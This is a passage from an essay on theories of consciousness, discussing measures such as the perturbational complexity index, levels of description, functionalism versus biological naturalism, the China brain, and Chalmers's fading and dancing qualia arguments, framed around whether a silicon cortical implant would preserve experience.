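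The index has some of the features of a law. It holds across sleep, several drugs and brain injury, and it supports counterfactuals: an awake person who scores 0.5 would have scored below 0.31 under propofol anaesthesia. It is less like a law in that the figure of 0.31 depends on the coil, the electrodes and the signal processing, and has been calibrated only on human brains. Applying the index to an unresponsive patient assumes that the injury has not broken the connection between complexity and experience. That assumption is reasonable for a brain similar to those in the original group, but becomes less so the more the brain differs from them.

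The index would probably show that the surgeon's patient was conscious, since most of the cortex is still living tissue, but it would not show how red looks to them.

### Whether grand theories have helped

The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue in "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?" (*Neuron*, October 2026) that theories such as these have not been worth the effort. They complain that a grand theory can absorb almost any result, because failed predictions are explained away as "implementation problems" and contradictory data as "boundary conditions". They point out that both theories came through Cogitate largely intact, although the data had challenged predictions on both sides. Both men also helped write *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, an earlier critique of integrated information theory.

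In a careful experiment in 2006, Adrian Owen's team asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Some later patients answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity for yes and the other for no. No theory of consciousness had predicted these results, which changed how doctors think about such patients.

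The example is strong, partly because imagining tennis on request works much like a report. But the task reveals consciousness only in patients who can hear, understand and follow instructions. The perturbational complexity index needs none of these abilities, and its inventors arrived at it with the help of a grand theory. The theories have therefore been of some practical use, even if the index does not show that any of them is true. Somebody also has to generalise from careful experiments before the surgeon can use them to judge what to expect from a silicon device.

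Cleeremans and colleagues are more hopeful, though they share some of the worries. One recent review found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Another found that only 15 per cent of experiments on the main theories had challenged one, and that 7 per cent had tested more than one theory at once. Cleeremans and colleagues think that joint tests by supporters of rival theories, more precise theories and closer attention to what experiences are like will help. They also note that researchers have abandoned some ideas, such as the once popular view that consciousness depends uniquely on brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second. That idea was specific enough for evidence to count against it, which supports Goodale and Owen's complaint about vaguer ideas but also shows that the field can correct itself.

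Almost all this evidence is about vision. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* traces this focus to a 1990 paper by Francis Crick and Koch, who chose to study vision because they expected pain, thought and other kinds of experience to use similar mechanisms. If the mechanisms differ, even a law that perfectly fits how people see faces and letters could fail for pain.

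*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that researchers learned more from Cogitate about their measurements than about the theories. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, question something more basic, the common assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. They think this assumption has led the field into its current impasse, and they suggest that experience may be more uneven than it seems. If so, a person who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds might not experience it for the whole 1.5 seconds, and neither lasting activity at the back of the cortex nor a second burst at the front would be a fair test. Asking volunteers whether their experience had gaps would not easily settle the matter, because they would have to answer from memory, which may have filled the gaps in.

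## Which details of construction a law might mention

A law of consciousness would have to refer to some feature of the brain, and many features occur together. When someone sees a face, neurons fire, chemicals cross the gaps between them, cells burn sugar, and information about the face reaches areas that control speech and memory. A law that referred only to the information could also apply to a silicon device that processed the same information, which a law requiring the chemicals would exclude.

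Researchers cannot leave out the engineering details, because, as with the two alarm clocks, what counts as an engineering detail depends on the description. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives an example from computer engineering. Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on natural selection to design circuits on rewirable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on where certain components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by running the procedure on chips in fridges set to different temperatures. An ordinary circuit diagram shows neither the components' physical positions nor the room's temperature, so a copy built from the diagram might not have worked. Natural selection produced the brain without any diagram, so nobody can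 look up which of its features matter.

### A tomato sorter at five levels

Chandaria and colleagues arrange theories of consciousness by how much detail each one needs, distinguishing five levels of description. Descriptions at all five levels can be true at once of the same system, such as a worker in a packing house who separates ripe tomatoes from green ones.

1. Behaviour. This description covers only what goes in and what comes out: red tomatoes end up in the left crate and green ones in the right. A machine that looked up every response in an enormous table could fit it too.
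2. Computation. This adds the steps in between, such as comparing a tomato's colour with a remembered standard and noticing when the answer is uncertain. A digital computer could follow the same steps.
3. Physical causal structure. This adds which physical parts act on which. Neurons in the worker's early visual areas influence neurons in later areas, which influence them in return. A conventional computer lacks this arrangement even if it follows the worker's steps, but an artificial network with the right two-way connections could have it.
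4. The organism. This adds how the worker stays alive. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within limits, the brain tracks how the body is doing, and hunger eventually sends the worker to lunch. An artificial network that had nothing to keep alive would not fit.
5. The organism and its surroundings. The worker turns a tomato under the lamp and the shine slides across its skin. Each movement changes what the worker sees, and the worker has learned how. Two organisms that regulated themselves identically could still differ in this respect.

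Each description includes everything in the one before and adds more detail, so two systems that match at level 3 also match at levels 1 and 2. Two systems that match at level 1 may differ at every other level. Chandaria and colleagues chose these five levels because they mark where existing theories disagree, and would add another if a new theory required it.

Some theories could belong at more than one level. According to global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. If the broadcast is a step in a program, the theory belongs at level 2. If it has to be a physical event in which distant neurons excite one another and keep the activity going, the theory belongs at level 3. The experiments on faces and letters cannot distinguish these versions, because in a human brain the broadcast is both.

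### The critical level

Let D(s) be the description of a system s at some level, and E(s) its experience. Experience supervenes on that level if, for any two systems s and t that the laws of nature allow,

D(s) = D(t) → E(s) = E(t)

If systems that match at one level of description must have the same experiences, so must systems that match at any finer level, because systems that match in more detail also match in less. The critical level is the coarsest level at which this is true. A coarser description would group together systems that have different experiences, and a finer one would include details that make no difference to experience. For a science of consciousness, an engineering detail is anything that a description at the critical level leaves out.

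Chandaria and colleagues call the idea of a single critical level an idealisation. A theory might require both a certain kind of computation and a certain kind of body, in which case they take the critical level to be the finest one that any part of the theory needs. Choosing a level also leaves much undecided. Someone who chooses computation, for example, still has to say whether a workspace must have a limited capacity.

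### Why the right program might be enough

Computational functionalism puts the critical level at level 2, which means that carrying out the right computations is enough for conscious experience. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain would similarly feel nothing. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a program simulating a pocket calculator really does add, because adding requires only the right pattern of steps. A hurricane also requires water and wind, which the simulation leaves out. Searle's example therefore shows that some things need more than a program, but not that experience is one of them.

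One argument for the view comes from studies that compare conscious with unconscious processing in people. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) points out that these studies have implicated functions, such as making information widely available and judging one's own mental states. Many functions that depend on living tissue in people don't depend on it elsewhere. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) gives the example of adding whole numbers, which relies on biology in a brain but not in a calculator.

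These examples are all abilities, however. Machines can add because adding is something a system does, and whether experience is also something a system does is disputed. Functionalists can fairly ask why experience should be the exception. Their opponents can reply, as Chalmers argues, that explaining an ability does not explain experience.

### One gate from wires, another from water pipes

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that functionalists have overlooked an alternative. An AND gate gives an output only when both its inputs are on. An engineer can make one from a wire with two switches in a row, so that current flows only if both are closed, or from a pipe with two valves in a row. The two gates carry out the same computation by different means, and enough of either kind could in principle make a whole computer.

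Block calls the currents and water flows subcomputational because they are the lower-level processes that carry out the computation. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises the proposal that the biological processes carrying out the brain's computations may themselves be necessary for consciousness. Humans have both the computations and the biological processes, so evidence from ordinary human brains fits this proposal as well as it fits functionalism. Block doesn't say exactly which process is needed, but one candidate is neurons' release of chemicals that open channels in the next cell.

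One could object that wires and pipes also differ in what they do. Pressure builds up behind a closed valve, and water takes time to arrive. A description fine enough to tell the gates apart may just be a more detailed account of their functions. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Block admits that people could argue over whether the underlying processes are computational too, but replies that at some lower level they are not. Chandaria and colleagues mention a long tradition in philosophy which holds that there is no such level, because physics describes even particles only by how they behave. If that tradition is right, Block's view would be a very fine-grained kind of functionalism.

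Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asks whether the two camps then differ only in degree. They may, but the difference would still matter to the surgeon. A law that mentions the opening of channels in a cell excludes an ordinary silicon chip, even if people call the law functionalist.

### The right program on the wrong machine

Integrated information theory puts the critical level at level 3. In the two-switch machine described earlier, each switch copies the other's last state. A computer can simulate this machine by storing two digits and swapping them once a second, and the digits will change exactly as the switches would. But each switch acts directly on the other, whereas the two places in the computer's memory do not, because a processor fetches the digits, swaps them and writes them back.

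The same applies to a simulation of the tomato sorter's brain. The program could include every influence of one neuron on another, while the hardware moved numbers between memory and processor according to a schedule. According to the theory, the computer could run this program perfectly and still lack the causal structure that the worker's experience requires.

According to the theory, a silicon chip whose parts acted on one another as neurons do would have the same experience as the neurons. Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nervous systems, and a few designs use the same components to store and process information. These chips may come closer to what the theory requires. On Block's view, such a chip might still have no experience, because experience may also depend on the chemistry of neurons.

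Seth describes an argument from Derek Shiller that suggests why physical causes might matter even if the program is right. A bucket of water contains a huge number of moving molecules, and if the water is divided into parts in a sufficiently contrived way, their motion might briefly mirror the organisation of a brain. To avoid concluding that the bucket has a mind, functionalists need rules about what can count as a part. One of Shiller's rules is that the parts must play their roles because of their own causal powers. Shiller argues that current neural network programs do not satisfy such rules.

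A functionalist can accept part of this. An ordinary computer would have responded correctly to different inputs, and the bucket would not, so a rule about counterfactuals already separates them. The bucket example is a good reason to include some physical condition in the law, but it doesn't show that the condition must be the one integrated information theory proposes.

### Living matter

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He argues partly that nobody can separate a brain's program from its machinery the way engineers can with a computer. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes,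 the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the cell's signalling depends partly on how the cell maintains itself.

Timing is another difference between brains and computers. In Alan Turing's definition of computation, which covers ordinary digital computers, only the order of the steps matters, so a program gives the same answer whether each step takes a billionth of a second or a year. In a brain, the exact timing of signals may affect what happens next.

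Seth suggests measuring how independent the levels of description are. A level is causally closed if acting on the finer details gives no further control over what happens at that level. Engineers design computers so that this is true of software, and researchers could test whether it is true of neural activity. The measurement would show which details affect the brain's later activity. It would not directly identify the critical level for experience because, as Block's view allows, a detail could affect how things feel without affecting later activity.

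Seth's positive case begins with the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the outside world and others are about the body. The brain uses those about the body mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while a table looks like an object in a particular place. Staying alive also depends on every cell continually rebuilding its own parts and boundary. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. He concludes that the guesses behind experience may be inseparable from living matter.

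The examples of nitric oxide and spikes show more about how hard it is to copy a brain than about experience. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, a silicon brain isn't a functional duplicate, and functionalists never claimed that a poor copy would be conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that a physical difference between a biological process and a simulated one does not by itself show that biology is necessary for consciousness. The argument about emotions is more relevant, because it connects a fact about living things to a fact about how experiences feel. But a functionalist could reply that regulating something is what matters, and that a machine could regulate its own parts.

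Besides Seth's definition, De Weerd describes a version on which some biological property is necessary for consciousness under the actual laws of nature. Both dualists and physicalists can accept this version. It also doesn't require a conscious system to be alive, since an artificial system might have the relevant property, perhaps a kind of metabolism, without being a living thing. The choice of definition matters in the surgeon's case because the patient remains alive whatever the new piece of cortex is made of, so the claim that only living systems are conscious doesn't settle whether red will look the same. A more specific law would have to specify which processes must occur in the part that handles colour.

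| View | What the device would have to copy for red to look the same |
|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The steps of the processing |
| Integrated information theory | Which physical parts act on which |
| Block's proposal | Perhaps also the chemical means by which neurons signal |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Perhaps also the processes by which cells maintain themselves |

### Two reasons why biology might matter

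Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological views into two types. On a Type A view, a machine could in principle process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience, because it isn't biological. This is similar to the view that logic gates made of water pipes would give a different experience from gates made of wires, or no experience. On a Type B view, living things can process information in ways that nothing else can, and experience depends on that processing.

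Klatzmann and Doerig think that no experiment could support a Type A view, but that researchers can test a Type B view if its supporters identify something that only living systems can do and show that it matters for experience. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody has yet done both for the same feature. For example, experiments link consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines signals arriving on its branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same.

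The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, while a digital computer has to round its numbers. In a chaotic system, tiny rounding errors grow until the simulation and the real system are in quite different states. Weather is chaotic, so forecasts for particular days soon go wrong, but computers can still capture how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Similarly, a digital computer could fail to follow a particular brain from moment to moment and still capture whatever matters for experience.

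A Type B view and computational functionalism could both be true, if the right processing were enough for experience but only living things could carry it out. Both are false if integrated information theory is right, because on that theory experience requires more than running the right program but does not require life.

Some views don't fit neatly into the two types. Klatzmann and Doerig describe Type A as the view that what matters is what biology is made of, not what it does. But burning sugar is something a cell does, and it isn't obviously a way of processing information. Someone who thinks metabolism itself is necessary for experience, whatever its effect on the brain's signals, would count as Type A, even though their view is about an activity and not a material. The two types actually differ in whether the biological feature affects the processing, and so what people can report.

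### What jade suggests about laws

Even if the critical level is functional, a law discovered in one kind of system may not hold in another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued for this in 1992 with the example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a jeweller finds that hundreds of pieces of jade all have a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. If every piece happened to be jadeite, the finding would not extend to nephrite, whose density is about 3.0.

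Kim thought that functional kinds in psychology could be like jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If pain is whatever state does a certain job, a Martian could have pain that works by completely different means. Human pain and Martian pain would then be like the two minerals, and discoveries about one need not apply to the other. Kim concluded that psychology would break up into separate sciences, one for each kind of structure. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists found that broadcasting always goes with experience in human brains, their finding would be about broadcasting by neurons and might not apply to broadcasting by silicon chips.

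Jerry Fodor, a leading functionalist, replied in 1997 that jade is a poor comparison. To be jade is just to be one of two minerals, whereas a functional kind consists of things that work alike and can therefore obey the same laws. Fodor admitted that he didn't know why very different materials should ever obey the same high-level laws, but he thought the success of sciences other than physics shows that they do.

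Alarm clocks show what is right in both positions. Someone who has studied only spring-driven clocks can safely expect a battery clock to ring at the set time, because doing so is part of what makes something an alarm clock, but would be wrong to expect it to need winding, which depends on the spring. So a law carries over to other devices when it follows from their shared function, and may fail when it depends on how a particular device performs that function. Functionalists think that experience depends on function, as the ringing does, and Block suggests that it may depend more on the mechanism, as the winding does. Studying only human brains will not tell us which features follow from the function, just as studying only spring-driven clocks would not tell us this about alarm clocks.

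Kim's argument also causes trouble for laws about living tissue. An octopus's nervous system differs greatly from a person's, so a law about human neurons might not apply to it. Anyone who expects the law to cover octopuses but not chips needs a reason to think that an octopus's differences from a person are minor and a chip's are not. Shared chemistry could be such a reason, but only if chemistry matters to consciousness, which is the question at issue.

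### The dispute in *Nature*

In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi, who each support a different one of these views, published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and they want researchers to assume by default that AI is not conscious. According to Fleming's summary, the article relies on the difference between intelligence and consciousness, on challenges to computational functionalism, and on theories that tie consciousness to what a system is made of or how it is built.

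The conclusion about present-day computers is more secure than any single view behind it, because any one of the three might be enough on its own. But the views do not support one another as accounts of the law. Tononi's integrated information theory rules out ordinary computers because of how they are wired, but would allow a silicon chip with the right connections to be conscious. Seth's reasons concern life, and Block's concern the processes beneath the computation, so a chip that met Tononi's requirements might well fail to meet theirs.

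Fleming mainly criticizes the first argument. The article defines intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a psychologist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence. Even an ability that closely resembled human consciousness would count only as more intelligence. Fleming objects that this rules out conscious AI by argument rather than by experiment. Seth, Block and Tononi could reply that evidence might come from a machine's construction instead of its abilities, but they would first need to know which features of construction matter.

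In an earlier commentary on Seth's work, Fleming and Nick Shea argued that it is an empirical question whether functions such as planning and imagination need biological detail. These functions might turn out to depend on some neglected feature of brains and bodies, and Fleming and Shea think it arbitrary to suspect this only of consciousness. Fleming adds that even if researchers found such a feature, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

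Fleming and Shea's point is easy to apply to planning, because engineers can build a planner without the biological detail and see whether it plans. It is harder to apply to experience, because a machine that says it sees red has shown only that it can produce the words. There is therefore some reason to treat the two cases differently, but the difficulty of testing for experience is not evidence that biology matters.

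### How much depends on the choice of level

Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model to show how a person's choice of critical level affects their conclusions about a particular system. The user first says how likely each level is to be the critical one. The model then scores the system at each level, using a list of 37 indicators, and takes a weighted average:

overall result = sum over the five levels of (weight on the level × score at the level)

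They tried it on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, with two readings of the evidence. On the generous reading, the models meet most of the indicators for behaviour and computation but almost none at the finer levels. On the sceptical reading, the models can only pass conversational tests. They also included a fly, which has a body to keep alive but cannot hold a conversation. They chose all these settings for illustration rather than measuring them.

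| How the user weights the levels | Language model, generous reading | Language model, sceptical reading | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.397 | 0.005 | 0.913 |
| 80% on behaviour and computation | 0.793 | 0.009 | 0.841 |
| 80% on the organism and its surroundings | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.976 |

Across these assumptions, the results for language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues present this spread as a measure of how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, not as a range for the probability that a language model is conscious. The arithmetic supports their interpretation. Weighting the five levels equally gives behaviour and computation 40 per cent of the total, and the generous reading then produces 0.397. When the user raises that share to 80 per cent, it produces 0.793. The generous reading must therefore score nearly 1 at those two levels and nearly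 0 at the other three, so its result is almost exactly the weight the user gave to behaviour and computation.

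## What imagined minds built differently can and cannot show

Philosophers have tried to settle which level of description matters for consciousness by imagining systems that match a person at one level and differ at a finer one. If such a system would have the person's experiences, a law of consciousness can leave out the finer details; otherwise, it has to include some of them. Nobody can build such a system yet, and if someone did, it would describe the person's experiences as its own, whether or not it had them. The arguments therefore rest on what seems believable.

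### A nation that does the work of a brain

The best-known case is an argument against functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is a state with a certain causal role, whatever it is made of. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man follows a single rule. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on. Together the rules cover every state and input for a particular person, so the body behaves as that person would.

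Block replaced the men with the population of China, then about a billion people, to bring the case closer to something the laws of nature allow. Each citizen gets a two-way radio, satellites display the state card, and for one hour the country controls an artificial body. If the body stubs its toe, the right people press the right buttons and the body winces. Block asks readers whether the whole system, not the individual citizens, feels anything. Many find it hard to believe that the system is in pain. If they are right, the system is in the state that functionalists identify with pain but has no pain, so pain can't be that state.

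Block treats this reaction as a reason for doubt, not as proof. He acknowledges that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like a promising place to find pain either, but replies that we know brains can have experiences because we have both. We know nothing like that about the nation, and its winces are poor evidence of pain because its designers built it to wince as we do. But Chalmers points out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that it is just as hard to believe that 100 billion neurons could produce experience, and they do. The intuition is wrong in the one case where people can check it. That doesn't make it likely that the nation feels pain, but it means the strangeness of the idea is a weak reason to deny it.

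The size of the crowd is another problem. Each little man handles one combination of state and input, and 40 lamps, each on or off, already allow more than a trillion different inputs. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of people needed at no less than a 1 followed by 30 million zeros. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuitions about what it would feel are weak evidence. If each person did the job of one neuron instead, about 100 billion people would be enough. Either crowd would be very slow, but Block doubts that speed matters, because we might meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film.

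Another of Block's examples most naturally leads to the opposite judgement. In it, people smaller than electrons live in a distant part of the universe. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like those particles, forming what looks like oxygen and carbon. You settle there, breathe the air and eat the crops, and after a few years your body consists mostly of tiny spaceships. Block thinks you would still feel pain.

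Both stories contain huge numbers of people whose work keeps a mind going, or seems to. Block explains the difference this way: the spaceships leave the chemistry of your neurons unchanged, while the nation has no neurons. He suggests that our intuitions partly reflect a reasonable belief that our minds depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology. If so, our reaction to the nation is not independent evidence for that belief, because the belief helps produce the reaction.

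### Searle's silicon brain

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagines a patient who is going blind because the brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex, and then, as the damage spreads, into the rest of the brain. Searle describes three ways this could turn out:

1. The chips work perfectly, and the patient's mental life carries on as before.
2. The patient's experience slowly shrinks to nothing while the patient's behaviour stays the same.
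3. The patient's mental life carries on, but the patient gradually loses control of the body and ends up paralysed.

He tells the second version from the patient's point of view. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, without your control, that you see a red object.

Searle asks us to judge that all three outcomes are possible, and concludes that experience and behaviour can each occur without the other. That follows if "possible" means only that the stories contain no contradiction. But picturing the outcomes doesn't help us find out which one would actually happen.

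Chalmers accepts that the second story makes sense but argues that it won't happen if the chips do the neurons' work. The patient's new thoughts, such as horror at going blind, would need something physical to go with them. But the remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was calmly looking at a red object, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, so no part of the brain could support the horror. The third outcome is irrelevant to his principle because a paralysed patient no longer has the original functional organisation.

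### Replacing one neuron at a time

If Searle's trapped observer is ruled out, a patient whose experience is shrinking must be unaware of it. Chalmers built an argument on how odd that would be. He calls it the fading qualia argument, "qualia" being the felt qualities of experience. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person, which he calls Robot, has the same functional organisation as the person but no experiences. The argument then goes as follows:

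1. If Robot is naturally possible, so is a series of systems that leads from the person to Robot. Each has one more chip and one less neuron than the one before, and all have the same functional organisation.
2. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
3. It is implausible that experience vanishes suddenly.
4. It is implausible that experience fades away.
5. So it is implausible that Robot has no experiences.

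The first chip needs tiny converters that turn the chemical signals of neighbouring neurons into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, those chips can exchange digital signals directly. The silicon regions grow until no neurons are left, and along the way they need converters only at their edges.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other we know of. The breaking point would also be arbitrary, whether it came after a quarter of the neurons or half. One could even replace the decisive neuron a few molecules at a time and find the few whose replacement switched the experience off.

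Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is about halfway along the series and is watching a basketball game. The original person saw bright red and yellow uniforms, heard a roaring crowd and had a throbbing headache. Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, and (if beliefs depend on functional organisation) he believes what he says. He reasons well but is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. When we fall asleep, our abilities fade along with our experience, but Joe can still tell apart shades of red that all look the same to him.

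Chalmers allows that Joe is conceivable, meaning that his description contains no contradiction. But he is asking what could happen under the actual laws of nature, and he calls his case a plausibility argument, not a proof. An opponent can still hold that Robot is possible, but then has to accept either that conscious experience could disappear suddenly or that someone like Joe could exist.

How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they already believe. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that Robot would have no experiences, but only 10 per cent confident that experience could either vanish suddenly or fade unnoticed. If Robot could end up without experiences only in one of those two ways, the first figure can't be higher than the second. Chalmers thinks the 60 should come down, but someone with strong independent reasons to think that living tissue matters could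 raise the 10 instead.

Tiny people, instead of silicon, could replace the neurons one at a time, and the result would be much like Block's nation. The people could then take over one another's jobs until one person did everything, using a vast pile of written notes. Chalmers thinks this system would still have the original experiences, although that person would not. He starts with a person and asks when in the series the pain could have gone. Block reaches the opposite judgement about nearly the same system, after starting with a crowd and asking where the pain could be.

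### A switch between two circuits

The fading argument doesn't rule out red looking blue to Robot. The systems in between could then see shades of purple, and they wouldn't be badly wrong about anything, since their experiences would still be vivid and would differ in all the ways they claimed. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, called dancing qualia.

We could divide the replacement of the whole brain into ten stages. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to a change from red to blue, so in at least one stage, the experiences before and after must differ enough for a person who had both to tell them apart. The systems before and after that stage differ only in one circuit, which is made of neurons in the first and silicon chips in the second. We could then install the silicon circuit in the first system as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.

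In the surgeon's case, the patient looks at a tomato while the surgeon flips the switch back and forth. If the silicon circuit goes with an experience of blue, the tomato looks red to the patient, then blue, then red again. The patient notices no change, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals whichever circuit is working. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person paying close attention could miss such a large change.

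He admits several gaps in the argument:

- A change from dark red to a slightly darker red might consist of ten steps too small to notice.
- A circuit that worked much faster or slower than the original could not simply take its place, so the argument does not rule out that speed affects experience.
- The argument does not apply to colours at the edge of vision that nobody is attending to.
- The replaced part can't be too large. If it were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

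He thinks it would be odd for nature to allow only these exceptions. He also argues that if engineering details affect experience, the colours we experience may be changing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing. This is a good objection to the view that every detail matters. It is weaker against Block's more recent proposal about how neurons signal, because a neuron still signals chemically after some of its molecules are replaced by others of the same kind.

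Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he now prefers fading qualia. One weakness of the dancing qualia argument is that noticing a change involves comparing what you see now with what you remember seeing, and the imagined switch leaves all the machinery for that comparison exactly as it was. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would then miss a real difference in experience.

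### Whether the patient would know

Chalmers says there is no point in carrying out the switching experiment, because we already know that the subject will report a constant red. He thinks the report would nevertheless be hard to dispute. But a result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first, and here

P("still red" | red looks the same) = P("still red" | red now looks blue) = 1

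Whatever odds someone gave before the experiment, the report leaves them unchanged. The functional organisation guaranteed the words before anyone flipped the switch.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) rejects the neural replacement argument partly because the reports will be the same whether or not experience continues, so gradual replacement may be a situation in which we should expect introspection to fail. Anyone who doubts Robot's claim to see bright red has no obvious reason to trust Joe's, since the same pattern of causes produces both.

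Chalmers can reply that his argument relies on a general principle, not on Joe's word. The principle is that conscious beings who are rational and attentive can judge their own experiences fairly accurately. Joe and the patient with the switch would be exceptions to it, but Robot would not, because Robot has no experiences to be wrong about.

That principle needs support, and there seem to be exceptions. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that the damage has impaired how they form beliefs, whereas Joe's thinking works as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that if Joe's experiences have faded and his judgements about them have not, his introspection has gone badly wrong, which is a kind of impairment. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a fault must change functional organisation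 to count as an impairment, which a critic of his principle has no reason to accept. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis here, but thinks something bizarre is going on with Joe and wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

The principle is also a hedged law of the kind discussed earlier. All the evidence for it comes from people whose experiences and judgements both depend on neurons. It may be like the rule that links a car's top speed to the pressure on the pedal, which holds only while the engine stays the same. If chemistry matters to experience, replacing neurons with chips would break the link between what people experience and what they judge. Anyone who assumes that the link would survive has already assumed much of what the argument is supposed to establish.

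### Borderline experience and sudden loss

Mogensen suggests a third possibility besides sudden loss and fading, which a statue can illustrate. If admirers replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, it would start as a bronze of Aristotle and end up not being a bronze. In between, there would be no definite answer to whether it counted as a bronze. But at no stage would it be a bronze of Plato or a faint bronze of Aristotle.

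Suppose that the experience of watching the game is a particular pattern of brain activity. The pattern stays the same while chips replace neurons, but it gradually becomes unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. There is then no fact about whether Joe has the original experience, and he has no different experience, such as a dull one that he mistakes for a vivid one. Nor is the experience lost suddenly, because no single replacement takes a system from definitely having it to definitely lacking it.

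Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that a system must either have some experience or have none. Mogensen answers that brains evolved gradually from single cells, and that a sharp line between conscious and unconscious ancestors is hard to believe. Chalmers allows for a continuum and objects to what Joe would be like in the middle of it, so he denies that his argument is a slippery slope like the one that "proves" that one grain of sand is a heap. But if there is no fact about whether Joe has any experience, Joe is not clearly a conscious person who is wrong about his experience.

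The order of replacement causes trouble for Mogensen's view. Suppose the surgeon replaces all the neurons that handle vision and no others. It seems that Joe should now hear the crowd but see nothing, and not notice. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the hearing neurons contribute an experience only as part of a pattern that spans the whole brain, and that pattern now includes the chips. If the pattern counts as brain activity, Joe both hears and sees. If it doesn't, he does neither, and if it is a borderline case, so are his hearing and vision.

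On this view, experience requires a brain. The surgeon's patient still has a brain made almost entirely of living tissue, so the pattern would presumably still count as brain activity, and red would look the same as before. But if the surgeon kept adding chips, even to areas that have nothing to do with pain, at some point it would become unclear whether the patient could feel pain.

Other critics defend sudden loss. According to Mogensen, Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed in 2024 that the vividness of experience, H, might change over time according to the equation

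dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on the number of active neurons. H stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. One solution is H = 0, and the stable solution above zero is

H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2

When L is 0, H settles at 1. When L is −0.2, it settles at about 0.85, and when L is −0.25, at about 0.71. If L falls any further, the number under the square root becomes negative, so H can only settle at zero and experience ends. Losing one more neuron could therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid, even though the equation is continuous.

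This is a good reply to the claim that sudden loss would have to break a law. But Mogensen notes that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows this equation. H would also still pass through every value from 0.71 to 0, quickly or not, and during that time the patient would be in Joe's position.

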